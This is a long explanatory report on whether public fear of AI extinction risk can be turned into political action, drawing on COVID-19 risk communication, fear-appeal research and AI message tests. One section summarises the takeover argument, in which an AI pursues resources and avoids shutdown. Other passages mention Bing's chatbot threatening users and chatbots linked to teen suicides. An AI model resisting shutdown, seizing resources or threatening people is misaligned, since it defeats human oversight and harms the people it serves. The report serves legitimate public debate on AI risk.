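# Can public fear of AI risk be mobilised? Lessons from COVID-19 risk communication and its public champions

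## From a warning to public action: the question and the two cases

Risk communication is telling people about a danger so that they can judge it and respond. Governments, scientists and news organisations do it during epidemics, hurricanes and chemical spills, and psychologists have studied since the 1970s why some dangers alarm people and others don't. COVID-19 gave them a very large case to study. In a few weeks of early 2020, most Americans learned of a new virus, came to fear it and rearranged their lives. Two government doctors, Anthony Fauci and Deborah Birx, became familiar faces on television.

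Some researchers and campaigners believe that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone, and they would like the public to take that warning as seriously as it took warnings about COVID-19. Whether the pandemic offers them a model depends on three questions: can a campaign raise public fear of AI, does that fear lead people to act, and is raising it wise? Each needs its own answer, because a campaign could frighten millions of people who then carry on as before, or rouse them to demand a law that makes matters worse.

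### From hearing to acting

Several things usually have to happen before a warning changes anything:

1. People hear it.
2. They believe it, or at least think it possible.
3. They worry. Belief and worry together make up risk perception: how likely and how bad a person thinks a danger is, and how much it worries them.
4. They rank it above other problems. This is salience. Pollsters measure it by asking people to name the most important problems, which is a much harder test than asking whether a given danger worries them.
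5. They act, by protecting themselves, voting, protesting, giving money or pressing lawmakers. This is mobilisation.

The order is not strict. In 2020, for example, many people who were not very worried wore a mask because a shop required it. The list still helps to identify where a campaign stalls.

A warning about AI can reach many people without directing them towards public action. Matt Shumer's essay *Something big is happening in AI* (February 2026) told readers outside the technology industry that AI was about to do to their jobs what it had already done to his. X's view counter, which is not always reliable, showed 73 million views two days after he posted it, according to *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026). The essay is about work and doesn't mention extinction. It recommends paying $20 a month for the best model, practising with it for an hour a day,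 building up savings and rethinking what to tell children about careers. These are all private steps, and none involves putting pressure on government.

Warnings about extinction also seem to stall late. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and about children had the most potential to mobilise, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. A message test records what people say after reading something, so it can't show who would turn up at a protest, but the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes the largest danger will produce the largest response. The paper proposes mobilising people around everyday harms to raise the salience of AI in general. It is unclear whether laws that people demand over jobs would do much to prevent extinction.

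Dangers may also compete for attention. Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues (*Credible Threat*, 2020) surveyed 3,203 US adults in mid-April 2020, randomly assigning each to questions about either the coronavirus or climate change. The 800 who also answered a policy question leaned towards measures against whichever danger they had just been asked about, which fits the idea of a limited "worry budget". Yet people who wanted action on one danger were also disproportionately likely to want it on the other. For AI, the fear of crowding out looks exaggerated so far. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that people who read apocalyptic warnings about AI stayed just as alert to its present harms (University of Zurich, 2025).

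### Dread and unfamiliarity

Some dangers worry people more than others that kill more. To find out why, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on scales such as whether exposure is voluntary and whether science understands the risk. Slovic summarised the results in *Perception of risk* (1987). Most of the ratings clustered into two broad dimensions. Dread covers hazards that feel uncontrollable, catastrophic, involuntary and unfairly distributed. Unfamiliarity, which Slovic called "unknown risk", covers hazards that are new, invisible, delayed in their effects and poorly understood. The public's sense of how risky something is, and its demand for strict regulation, followed dread far more closely than the number of deaths.

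*Determining Risks with Statistics* (1985) gives the standard example. People rated nuclear power as involuntary, uncontrollable, unknown and potentially catastrophic. Cars, which kill far more people every year, aroused few of these concerns. They saw dynamite as deadly but fairly controllable. *High impact low probability events*, a recent review, points out that lay people weigh things a death count omits, such as the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations, so their ratings are not simply mistakes.

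The evidence is better for dread than for unfamiliarity. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 hazards, including artificial intelligence, on nine scales of Slovic's kind. Together, the scales explained about 82% of the variation in perceived risk. A single component, made up largely of dread-type ratings, correlated with perceived risk at 0.82. Unfamiliarity did not form a clean second dimension, and some of its scales belonged as much with dread. It is probably best to treat dread as a strong guide to public worry and unfamiliarity as a rough one.

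COVID-19 in early 2020 scored high on both. *Motivating Protective Behavior against COVID-19* classes pandemics as hard to observe, hard to control, catastrophic and fairly unknown to science. The Americans whom Bostrom and colleagues surveyed that April saw the virus as highly threatening and not very controllable, and thought science understood it less well than climate change. Unusually for a dreaded risk, COVID-19 also gave people something to do. Respondents thought that they personally could do more to slow the virus than to slow climate change, and felt a greater moral duty to do it.

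Placing advanced AI on these scales takes more guesswork. On its own, the extinction scenario belongs near the top of both, because nobody outside the industry chose it, it would kill everyone, nobody could reverse it, and the technology is new and opaque even to its makers. Part of the public already sees AI this way. In September 2025, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast about surveys in which Americans feared that AI was fundamentally uncontrollable. But "artificial intelligence" also refers to tools that help with homework and draft emails. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) notes that the more useful people find a technology, the safer they tend to think it is. Everyday AI may therefore reduce the dread that the extinction scenario would otherwise attract, whereas the coronavirus had no uses to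 offset people's fear of it. A survey rating of "AI" mixes views of the everyday tools with views of the extinction scenario.

### The epidemic in the United States

Fauci, a physician and immunologist, had directed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases since 1984. The institute funds and carries out research, and its director can advise a president but cannot close schools or require masks. Birx, a physician and former army colonel, was running the US government's global AIDS programme when Vice President Mike Pence named her White House coronavirus response coordinator in late February 2020. She pulled together data from states and agencies and helped draft national guidance. Both sat on the White House task force and spoke at its televised briefings, often beside President Donald Trump. Most of the legal power to restrict daily life lay with governors and local health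 officials.

The main events up to the vaccines were these:

- 21 January 2020: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, announces the first confirmed US case, in Washington State. Ten days later the administration declares a public health emergency and restricts entry from China.
- 25 February: Nancy Messonnier, a senior CDC official, tells reporters that the virus will spread within the country and that disruption to everyday life may be severe.
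- 11 to 16 March: the World Health Organization calls the outbreak a pandemic, Trump declares a national emergency, and the White House asks Americans to stay at home where they can for 15 days.
- 19 March: California orders residents to stay at home. Most other states follow within about three weeks.
- 3 April: the CDC, which had advised healthy people against masks, recommends cloth face coverings.
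- Late May: recorded deaths pass 100,000 while many states are reopening. A summer wave follows, then a much larger one in the autumn and winter.
- 11 December: the Food and Drug Administration authorises the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech. Vaccination outside trials starts on 14 December, as the death toll passes 300,000.
- 19 April 2021: every American adult is eligible for a vaccine.

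Eight weeks separate the first confirmed case from the first national request to stay at home.

### What the warnings about AI claim

People who warn that AI could cause human extinction are talking about systems that do not exist yet, or that companies are only now approaching. They argue, roughly, that AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly all mental work, including designing better AI. Engineers train these systems on data and do not write their behaviour line by line, so nobody can be sure what goals a system ends up with. On this argument, a system with the wrong goals would have reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. If it were capable enough, people could not stop it, and it might kill everyone, either deliberately or as a side effect of pursuing its goals. A separate worry is that people could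 use advanced AI to cause extinction, for instance by designing a pathogen.

People who accept the argument still differ widely on the odds, from a few per cent to near certainty. *Four new horsemen of an apocalypse* compares solar storms, super-volcanoes, high-mortality pandemics and misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend), and ranks AI as most likely the greatest threat. But it describes work on all four as speculative, because the catastrophes have not happened.

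### Where the two dangers differ

| | COVID-19 in 2020 | Extinction risk from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Countable deaths | Daily figures for each state; more than 300,000 US deaths by mid-December | None from systems escaping human control; the feared outcome can happen only once |
| Speed of feedback | Illness within days of infection, deaths within weeks | Test results and small incidents whose meaning experts dispute; perhaps nothing clearer until it is too late |
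| Protective steps open to an individual | Staying home, keeping distance, masks, later a vaccine | None that protects one person alone; votes, protests, donations and letters to lawmakers |
| Official bodies in charge | CDC, Food and Drug Administration, state and local health departments | No body of comparable standing; a few government institutes test models |
| Agreement among experts | Broad agreement that the virus was contagious and deadly; disputes over masks, schools and lockdowns | Deep disagreement over how likely extinction is, and how soon |
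| Who profits from the danger | Nobody from the virus itself, though some firms profited from the response | The companies that build the technology and their investors |

The missing protective steps matter a good deal because fear appeals, which try to change behaviour by describing a threat, usually also give the frightened person something to do.

The row on experts doesn't show that the two cases differ in who was more alarmed. In February 2020 epidemiologists were more alarmed than the public, and a health spokesperson's job was to close that gap. With AI, the public was more alarmed than the experts, at least in the 2025 Pew surveys. Wiblin described the difference between ordinary Americans and the largely optimistic AI insiders as "night and day". A citizen deciding whether to worry could get a fairly consistent answer from doctors in 2020, but would have found many AI experts less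 worried than the people around them.

### COVID as a comparison for AI

People concerned with AI have used the pandemic to illustrate what it feels like just before a great change, and have cited it as evidence of how governments behave when a danger arrives.

Shumer used COVID as an analogy. His essay opens in February 2020, when stockpiling toilet paper still looked eccentric, and places AI at the same point in "something much, much bigger than Covid". Critics quickly attacked the comparison. Pedro Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, objected that the virus was fast, biological and indifferent to human institutions, while AI reaches people through markets, regulation, procurement cycles and liability rules. John Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, also disagreed with the comparison in particular. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, a reply with nearly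 the same headline as Shumer's, granted that AI now completes complex tasks at record speed but called his essay's tone and other conclusions irresponsible. Pavón is right that institutions slow a technology's spread simply by delaying, which could not have slowed infection. His further remark that COVID needed no long essay to convince anyone it was real is weaker, because most people did need convincing in February 2020, and some Americans still doubted the danger after the deaths had begun.

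Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, was already drawing lessons for AI from the pandemic while the virus was still spreading, in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. Many people in the field had hoped that if AI became powerful gradually, society would have time to learn from experience, heed warning signs and agree that there was a problem. Krakovna observed that COVID had offered all of these chances. Countries failed to apply the lessons of the 2003 SARS outbreak, many wasted February when they could have been stocking protective equipment and building up testing, and articles in March were still calling the virus no worse than flu. One reply was that institutions took about two months to act, which is far too slow for a virus but might be quick enough for a problem that builds over years. Another was that people can choose not to deploy a dangerous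 AI system, a choice they don't have with a new virus. Both replies assume that the danger builds slowly and visibly.

Nate Soares (2022) drew the bleakest conclusion, in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*. A "warning shot" here is an AI disaster or near miss that alerts people before something worse, and many of Soares's colleagues were counting on one. Soares had treated pandemic policy as a practice run, with gain-of-function research as the test. This research includes experiments that make pathogens more contagious or more deadly. Its defenders were a small number of scientists with little money at stake, and a pandemic had just killed millions, yet by October 2022 governments had not restricted it. Soares reasoned that if they couldn't restrict such work even then, they would hardly restrain an industry with vast sums behind it when the argument for doing so was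 murkier. He considered two possible reasons for more hope. AI might need only modest government action, or the sensible advisers might have been too junior during the pandemic and would carry more weight next time. He had some sympathy with the second but doubted that it would make much difference.

People who replied to the post mostly objected to drawing a general rule from one case. They pointed out that governments did act on the Y2K computer bug, on poorly guarded Soviet nuclear weapons and on tracking asteroids. A reader in Britain had found pandemic policy there surprisingly easy to influence. Another reader blamed the loss of $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from President Biden's spending plans partly on the lack of any grassroots support. That would make it a failure of mobilisation more than proof that governments can't learn. Soares's defenders answered that these successes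 don't help much because AI is harder than any of them.

Later events have weakened the central example somewhat. In May 2025 Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, so it is no longer accurate to say that "governments did nothing". But the order came more than five years after the outbreak and fell well short of the global ban Soares had in mind.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, shares much of Soares's pessimism but thinks the problem lies in what people believe before a disaster. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Elmore imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another a bad software update, and a family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the true cause, most of the public has settled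 on an explanation or moved on. Elmore concludes that a disaster works as a warning only for people who already have some idea of what it would mean, so campaigners have to do the slow work of persuading people beforehand.

The discussion under Elmore's post gives two more reasons for doubt. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Nothing terrible happens in a near miss, so people can take it as proof that the danger was overblown. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, people turned the threats into songs and jokes. A commenter also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the view that AI will probably kill everyone, who complains that after COVID about half the United States no longer wanted vaccines. Yudkowsky assumes that the virus was synthetic, which is disputed, and "half" is imprecise.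 But vaccine refusal did grow after the pandemic, so a frightening event can evidently leave part of the public less willing to follow expert advice.

Opinion in the field has since moved a little. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that the old assumption that AI would go from seeming fine to causing a catastrophe, with no public sign in between, now looks weaker. It also argues that almost nobody is planning for ambiguous events.

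Some warnings do move governments fast. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* recalls the launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Americans had been vaguely aware of Soviet bombs and missiles without much alarm. A US admiral dismissed the satellite as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch", but the public reasoned that a country that could put up a small satellite could put up a larger one with a nuclear warhead. Sputnik killed nobody, and everyone knew at once who had launched it, so there was none of the confusion of Elmore's hospitals. But it led to a space race. A government startled by a display of what AI can do might likewise decide to build it faster, which is the opposite of what most people who warn of extinction want.

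## When fear makes people act, and when it does not

A fear appeal is usually a conditional threat. *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19* gives the standard structure: adopt the behaviour we recommend, or something very bad will happen to you. Psychologists have tested such messages since the 1950s, mostly on health topics such as smoking, tooth decay and HIV. On average the messages work, but only slightly. How well they work seems to depend a good deal on the part that tells people what to do.

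### Witte's model

The communication researcher Kim Witte published the extended parallel process model in 1992, and health researchers still use it. *Knowledge, risk perception and uptake of COVID-19 vaccination among internally displaced persons*, for example, applied it to people who had fled their homes in north-east Nigeria. According to the model, a person who hears a warning makes two judgements:

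1. Threat. Could this happen to me (susceptibility), and how bad would it be (severity)? Someone who sees little threat ignores the message and goes no further.
2. Efficacy. Would the recommended action work (response efficacy), and could I carry it out (self-efficacy)?

Frightened people who are confident in the recommended action take it, a response Witte called danger control. Those without that confidence can't do much about the danger, so they try to manage their fear instead. They deny the danger, avoid the news, mock the messenger or decide that nothing can be done. Witte called this fear control. The model implies that if people doubt the remedy, campaigners who frighten them more could make them less likely to act.

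Suppose a woman in Ohio hears in early April 2020 that the virus is spreading in her county and killing people the age of her father, who is 70. She is frightened. Officials advise her to wear a cloth mask in shops and stay six feet from other people until 30 April, when the federal guidelines expire. She has some doubts about masks, because the CDC advised against them until that week, but she can see that keeping her distance makes the virus harder to catch. She can sew a mask, judge six feet and bear a month of this, so she follows the advice.

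Her brother works in a meat-packing plant. He believes the same news and is as frightened by it as she is, but he can't follow the advice, because he can't keep six feet away from his co-workers and can't afford to stay at home. Under Witte's model, he is more likely than she is to decide that COVID-19 is only flu, or to stop watching the news.

Suppose that in 2026 a campaigner tells the same woman that AI could escape human control and kill everyone, perhaps within ten years, and asks her to email her senator in support of an international pause. The severity could hardly be greater. Her susceptibility is harder to convey, because "everyone" includes her but nothing in her own life points to the danger, and she may dismiss the message. If she does become frightened, she can write the email in ten minutes. But it protects her only if the senator takes notice, enough other people write, Congress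 passes a law, and other countries agree to something similar, and she has no way of checking any of this. Her self-efficacy is therefore high but the response efficacy is very low, and the model predicts that she will find a way to stop worrying. She may tell herself that someone is always predicting the end of the world, or that the companies will sort it out.

Another difference is that Witte's model grew out of health campaigns, where the person who acts is usually the one who benefits. Emailing a senator brings the sender no such private benefit.

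### What the experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 articles containing 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared a group that saw a frightening message with a group that saw a milder one or none, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The average difference between the groups was 0.29 of a standard deviation (d = 0.29). The average person who saw the more frightening message therefore responded more favourably than about 61% of the comparison group; if the message had no effect, that figure would be 50%.

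That is a modest effect, and it may be smaller among the general public. In the 45 general-population samples it was 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.29), compared with 0.34 among university students. The intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance, but a national campaign shouldn't count on getting the student figure.

Some kinds of message did better than others:

| Kind of message | Average effect (d) | Samples |
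|---|---|---|
| Included a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 92 |
| Included no such statement | 0.21 | 154 |
| Recommended a one-time action | 0.43 | 82 |
| Recommended a repeated action | 0.21 | 166 |
| Stressed severity and personal susceptibility | 0.39 | 78 |
| Stressed severity only | 0.23 | 125 |

The last two rows matter most for AI. Messages that stressed only how bad the outcome would be improved attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was uncertain (the interval runs from −0.08 to 0.42). Messages that also stressed the audience's own risk changed behaviour (0.24 to 0.63). A warning that says only that AI could cause extinction mostly stresses how bad the outcome would be. The result for one-time actions is more encouraging, since signing a petition or voting is a one-time action, though keeping a movement going for years is not. These comparisons are between different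 experiments, which may also have differed in other ways.

Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis included 21 samples in which researchers had tested at least three levels of fear. In these, the most frightening messages did no better or worse than the moderately frightening ones (d = −0.05). The meta-analysis also found no type of message, action or audience for which fear appeals reliably backfired. Messages without any statement about efficacy still had a positive effect, which counts against the stricter reading of Witte's model, that fear works only when the audience has a remedy it believes in.

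It would be tempting to conclude that campaigners can frighten people without offering them anything to do.

But leaving efficacy out of a message is different from having an audience that doubts the remedy. Smokers already know that the remedy is to stop smoking, whereas most people have no idea what they could do about AI. Wong and Cappella's anti-smoking experiment, one of the larger ones in the collection, fits Witte's model well. The frightening message had almost no effect on intentions among the 277 people who saw weak assurances about efficacy (d = −0.01), but it raised them among the 278 who saw strong assurances (d = 0.81).

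*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 158 comparisons and 19,736 people that counted only effects on intentions and behaviour. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 when they stated that the recommended action works and 0.18 when they did not. Telling people that they were capable of the action made no difference (0.29 with the statement, 0.31 without).

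If this carries over to AI, campaigners would do better to explain how emails have changed a senator's vote before, and how a law would restrain the companies, than to stress how easy it is to email a senator. The finding has weaknesses, though. Messages that cast doubt on the action did no worse than messages that left the subject out, which is odd if belief in the action matters most. And only one experiment in the database varied the two kinds of efficacy separately. It concerned exercise, with 40 women in each comparison, and by Tannenbaum and colleagues' calculations the frightening message had its largest effect on the women who received no efficacy information. With groups that small, this may well be noise.

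Bigsby and Albarracín found an effect of 0.06, close to zero, for messages about the environment or society, across 11 comparisons and 2,228 people. This result should worry AI campaigners most because, as with AI, one person acting alone can achieve little on these issues. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a larger effect of 0.24 for the same category, but they also counted attitudes. Fear may change what people think about a shared problem more readily than what they intend to do about it.

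Researchers still disagree about whether campaigns should use fear, partly because few experiments observe behaviour. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* traces the argument back to at least the 1960s and lists seven published comments on one recent paper by Gerjo Kok and colleagues, who hold that fear appeals work only in rare cases and otherwise trigger defensive reactions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, most published since 2020, and found that frightening messages often improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the 54 checked whether people got vaccinated. It compared a flipchart about tetanus with and without a fear appeal and found the same uptake for both.

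### Fear and compliance during COVID-19

People who feared the virus more reported doing more to avoid it. *Functional Fear Predicts Public Health Compliance in the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Harper, Satchell and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 324 people online on 27 and 28 March 2020, about four in five of them in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their fear on a seven-item scale and reported how much they had changed seven behaviours, including hand washing, travel and social distancing. Fear correlated with behaviour change at r = 0.31 and accounted for about a tenth of the variation in it. Political orientation had almost no relationship with behaviour change (r = 0.04).

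Harper and colleagues called this fear "functional", but two of the seven behaviours they counted as good responses were stockpiling food and stockpiling medicine, which governments were asking people not to do. More fearful participants also reported more symptoms of anxiety (r = 0.69) and depression (r = 0.49). And a single survey can't show whether the fear or the behaviour came first. Fear may have led people to stay at home, but staying at home and washing their hands often may also have made them more afraid.

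Later work makes the link between fear and action look stronger. *Affective States During the First Wave of the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that fear-related feelings were the strongest predictor of compliance from the beginning of the wave to its aftermath. *Managing Fear During Pandemics*, a review, describes a study in which the fear clearly came before the action. People's fear at the start of the pandemic predicted whether they took a vaccine 14 months later.

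Feeling able to follow the advice also mattered. In *An application of the extended parallel process model to protective behaviors*, Yoon, You and Shon (2022) surveyed 813 adults in South Korea. Those who felt able to follow the advice reported better hygiene and more distancing, and were less fatalistic about the virus. This is compatible with Bigsby and Albarracín, who found no benefit from telling people that they are capable, because being told this does not necessarily make people feel it. A leaflet saying that distancing is easy, for example, would not have given the Ohio woman's brother the space to stay six feet from others.

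The largest experiment to test whether more frightening messages would improve compliance suggests that they would not. Dorison, Coles and colleagues (2022), in *In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety*, tested 15,929 people in 84 countries between April and September 2020. Everyone read the same four recommendations: stay at home, avoid unnecessary shops, wear a mask in public and isolate after exposure. Half read a version that stressed what they could gain by protecting themselves and others, and half read one that stressed what they could lose, with lines such as "There is so much to lose."

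The loss version made people more anxious, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale (d = 0.25). That was nearly one and a half times the difference in anxiety between people who had and hadn't been personally exposed to the virus. Intentions to follow the advice barely changed, rising by 0.03 points on a seven-point scale, which could easily be chance, and slightly fewer people asked for more information. The results were similar across countries and wordings.

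The frightening version had almost no room to raise people's intentions, which already averaged 6.47 out of 7. People had been watching the news for months and were about as willing to act as they were going to be. Most people have barely thought about acting on AI, so there is plenty of room to raise their intentions. But Dorison and colleagues also asked about government policy, such as whether health officials should do everything in their power even if it severely limited daily life. Those answers were not bunched at the top of the scale, and the frightening version hardly changed them either. This finding is harder to set aside, because support for government action is most of what AI campaigners want.

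The experiment compared two versions of a warning, rather than a warning with no warning, so it doesn't show that telling people about the virus was pointless. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* reviews the case against frightening messages, but it treats "fear appeal" and "loss framing" as the same thing, which makes the evidence against fear look stronger than it is. The two are different, because a message can describe a lethal danger in full and still put its advice in terms of lives saved.

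*The Role of Death-Anxiety-Induced Fear of COVID-19* (Kehr, Bakaç and colleagues, 2022) found a similar gap between behaviour and politics in a survey of 313 people in New York City. People with more anxiety about death feared the virus more and complied more with the rules, but they were no more likely to accept the rules as right. Compliance was enough to slow an epidemic because the rules already existed, whereas campaigners on AI need people to want new rules.

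### Which warnings about AI move people

In 2023 the main question was whether a news item could persuade anyone that AI might cause extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that campaigns on the subject, asked American and Dutch participants which events might wipe out humanity, before and after showing them articles and videos about AI. Many gave AI more weight afterwards. Participants could have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear, and the researchers didn't follow them for long. Still, the results suggest that the idea was not too strange for an ordinary audience.

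Hoes and Gilardi ran a much larger set of tests, with three experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophe, about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms, which remained the greater worry throughout. So a few headlines can raise fear of extinction, at least for the length of a survey, but the experiments did not measure whether people would act on it.

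*From Catastrophic to Concrete* came closer to that. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes (children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction). On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the best and the worst at making them likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. A message scored well if people often chose it as best and seldom as worst. Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children were close behind, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

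"Potential to mobilise" therefore means ranking above other messages about AI. The test didn't measure any action, such as signing a petition, and had no control group that saw no message, so it can't show whether any of the 18 messages would make people act. One message has to rank last even if all of them work. If an extinction message persuaded one reader in ten to write to Congress and a jobs message persuaded one in eight, the extinction message would still rank lower. It is also possible that none of the messages would persuade anyone.

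Three messages per theme is also a small number to generalise from. One message, about an AI therapist who made someone doubt what was real, lowered the mental health theme's average, which rose to zero, the middle of the scale, without it. In the detailed results, extinction ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds, although the paper's summary puts it last in all demographics.

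The jobs theme beat the others, but it may not lead people to act politically. People in the focus groups cared a great deal about losing work to AI but rarely connected it with politics. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position, which is much the same private response that Shumer's essay recommended.

The paper's authors have a stake in the answer. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public with AI risk. The other two work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and they want laws that would reduce that danger, so they are not trying to play down extinction. But Seismic had already published a report on the everyday concerns that people connect with AI, and the new test supported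 the strategy it was developing. That is a reason to want an independent repeat of the test, but not to dismiss the result.

They also looked for the people easiest to mobilise. Using surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, they sorted respondents into 20 groups and recommended two. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot and fear for their own jobs. "World Guardians" are older and better off, vote and sign petitions, and worry more about future generations than about themselves. The researchers chose these groups partly because their members already take more civic action than average, so a campaign that reached them would look successful even if its message had no effect. World Guardians also seem like people who might respond to a warning about humanity's future, but nobody has reported how they responded to extinction messages.

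A better experiment would show each person one message or none, attach the same request to every message, and count the emails people send. It could also vary whether the message explains how an email might help. If Bigsby and Albarracín are right, that explanation could matter more than whether the message is about jobs or extinction.

### Why extinction came last

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* offers three psychological explanations for why extinction messages performed poorly, but acknowledges that it has no direct evidence for them in the case of AI.

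The first is that people avoid thinking about death. It draws on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of mortality make people defensive, so they cling to their existing worldview and reject the message. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several of the theory's predictions, using 89 samples in which the message explicitly mentioned death, and found support for none. The only hint in its favour came from messages that asked people to give up something that boosted their self-esteem. Those that mentioned death had a slightly negative effect (−0.11), compared with 0.48 for those that didn't, but the 0.48 comes from only six samples and the difference could be chance. Kehr and colleagues found that in New York, anxiety about death was associated with more compliance.

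The AI results don't fit the explanation well either. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, a grim subject, did better than those about inequality and mental health. The stories that the paper presents as most gripping are about teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. People were evidently willing to read about death when it happened to a named person with a family. Worldwide Google searches for "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" both jumped in August 2025, when the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine was in the news.

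The second explanation is that people misjudge exponential growth. Experiments since the 1970s have shown that they misjudge it badly, and that education only partly corrects this. If ten people have a virus and the number doubles every three days, more than 10,000 have it after a month, and few people guess anywhere near that. The bias could well make a detailed forecast such as *AI 2027*, in which AI systems speed up their own development, feel like science fiction. It is less clear why it should weaken a one-sentence message, since nobody has to extrapolate a curve to understand that AI might kill everyone. COVID also grew exponentially, and the bias probably helped to delay action in February 2020. But people did act in March, when they could see hospitals filling up, so the bias seems to explain why people act late better than why they don't act at all.

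The third explanation, that extinction lacks any personal reference point, is the most plausible. It fits the finding that fear appeals work better when they stress the audience's own susceptibility, and it fits the success of the messages about jobs and children. But the psychology that the paper cites for it shows only that people remember information better when they connect it with themselves, and they may remember a message without acting on it. Some of the details also fit the explanation poorly. The over-65s responded most strongly to the jobs messages, though most of them have retired, and people without children ranked the children messages second. Few Americans have any experience of weapons of mass destruction. Perhaps people need to be able to imagine someone being hurt, whether themselves or someone else.

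The paper comes close to this point in a footnote about *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion. Nuclear war was also an existential threat, but the paper argues that it wasn't abstract, because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If so, the obstacle for AI is the lack of a comparable disaster that people have seen or remember, rather than an aversion to thinking about death or the scale of the danger.

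Witte's model suggests two simpler explanations that the paper doesn't test. People may think extinction is unlikely, as the polls cited in the paper indicate, and so never get past the first judgement. Or they may take the risk seriously but not see how a petition could reduce it, since a law that keeps chatbots away from children is much easier to imagine than one that prevents extinction.

### The case for saying it plainly

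Some campaigners think it is a mistake to look for a subject that tests better. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave their 2025 book a blunt title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* uses that phrase as its example of a message that catches attention and is then dismissed. The book reached the *New York Times* bestseller list, but buying a book is a private act, and only a tiny fraction of the public needs to buy one to make it a bestseller.

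In his June 2025 essay *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argued for bluntness because listeners take their cue from the speaker. He thinks speakers who mention extinction apologetically, or hide it behind a more respectable worry, teach the audience that it is a slightly embarrassing thing to believe, while stating it as calmly as a doctor giving a diagnosis makes it possible to take seriously. Campaigners who lobby parliamentarians report something similar from their meetings. These people are all committed to the approach, and a politician in a meeting is a different audience from a stranger filling in a survey. But their accounts suggest that the speaker's tone matters, which surveys comparing single written sentences can't measure.

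A second argument is about what people will ask for once they are worried. Voters who worry about chatbots and children will want protection for children. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests that this pressure could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits, liability for harm and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could also help against larger dangers. It acknowledges that the result might instead be age limits and parental controls, and that campaigners would have to keep connecting child safety to the larger dangers. Those who prefer plain warnings reply that people who fear extinction at least already want protection from it, and that making the connection from child safety is the hard part, because a politician who has passed an age limit can fairly say that the problem has been dealt with.

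A campaigner who mainly fears extinction but talks in public only about jobs, because that message tests better, can be accused of manipulation when somebody finds out. Campaigners who worry about both can avoid this by saying so. The Hoes and Gilardi experiments suggest that talking about both has little downside, since hearing about one danger didn't make people care less about the other.

The evidence against plain warnings is weaker than the ranking suggests, but the evidence for them is mostly anecdotal. Both sides were also arguing about an audience that had heard little about extinction from anyone it recognised until the warnings of September 2026 and the polls that followed. The choice of which danger to stress may matter less than campaigners on either side think. According to the older and larger body of research, fear appeals work best when people think that the danger could reach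 them and that the proposed remedy would work. So far, AI campaigners have put far more effort into describing the danger than into explaining the remedy.

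## News coverage and party signals during COVID-19

Participants in a fear-appeal experiment hear what the researcher chooses, but Americans in early 2020 chose their own sources, and those sources disagreed about how dangerous the virus was. Two neighbours with the same chance of catching it could form very different ideas of the danger, depending on which programmes they watched and which politicians they trusted.

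### How alarm spreads or dies down

Roger Kasperson, Slovic and several colleagues proposed the standard account, the social amplification of risk, in 1988. Most people learn about a hazard from scientists, officials, journalists, campaigners and friends rather than from direct experience. Each of these sources passes on only part of what they have heard, with more or less alarm. In this theory, four things tend to raise alarm: a large volume of coverage, public disputes over the facts, dramatic presentation, and words or images that remind people of something they already fear.

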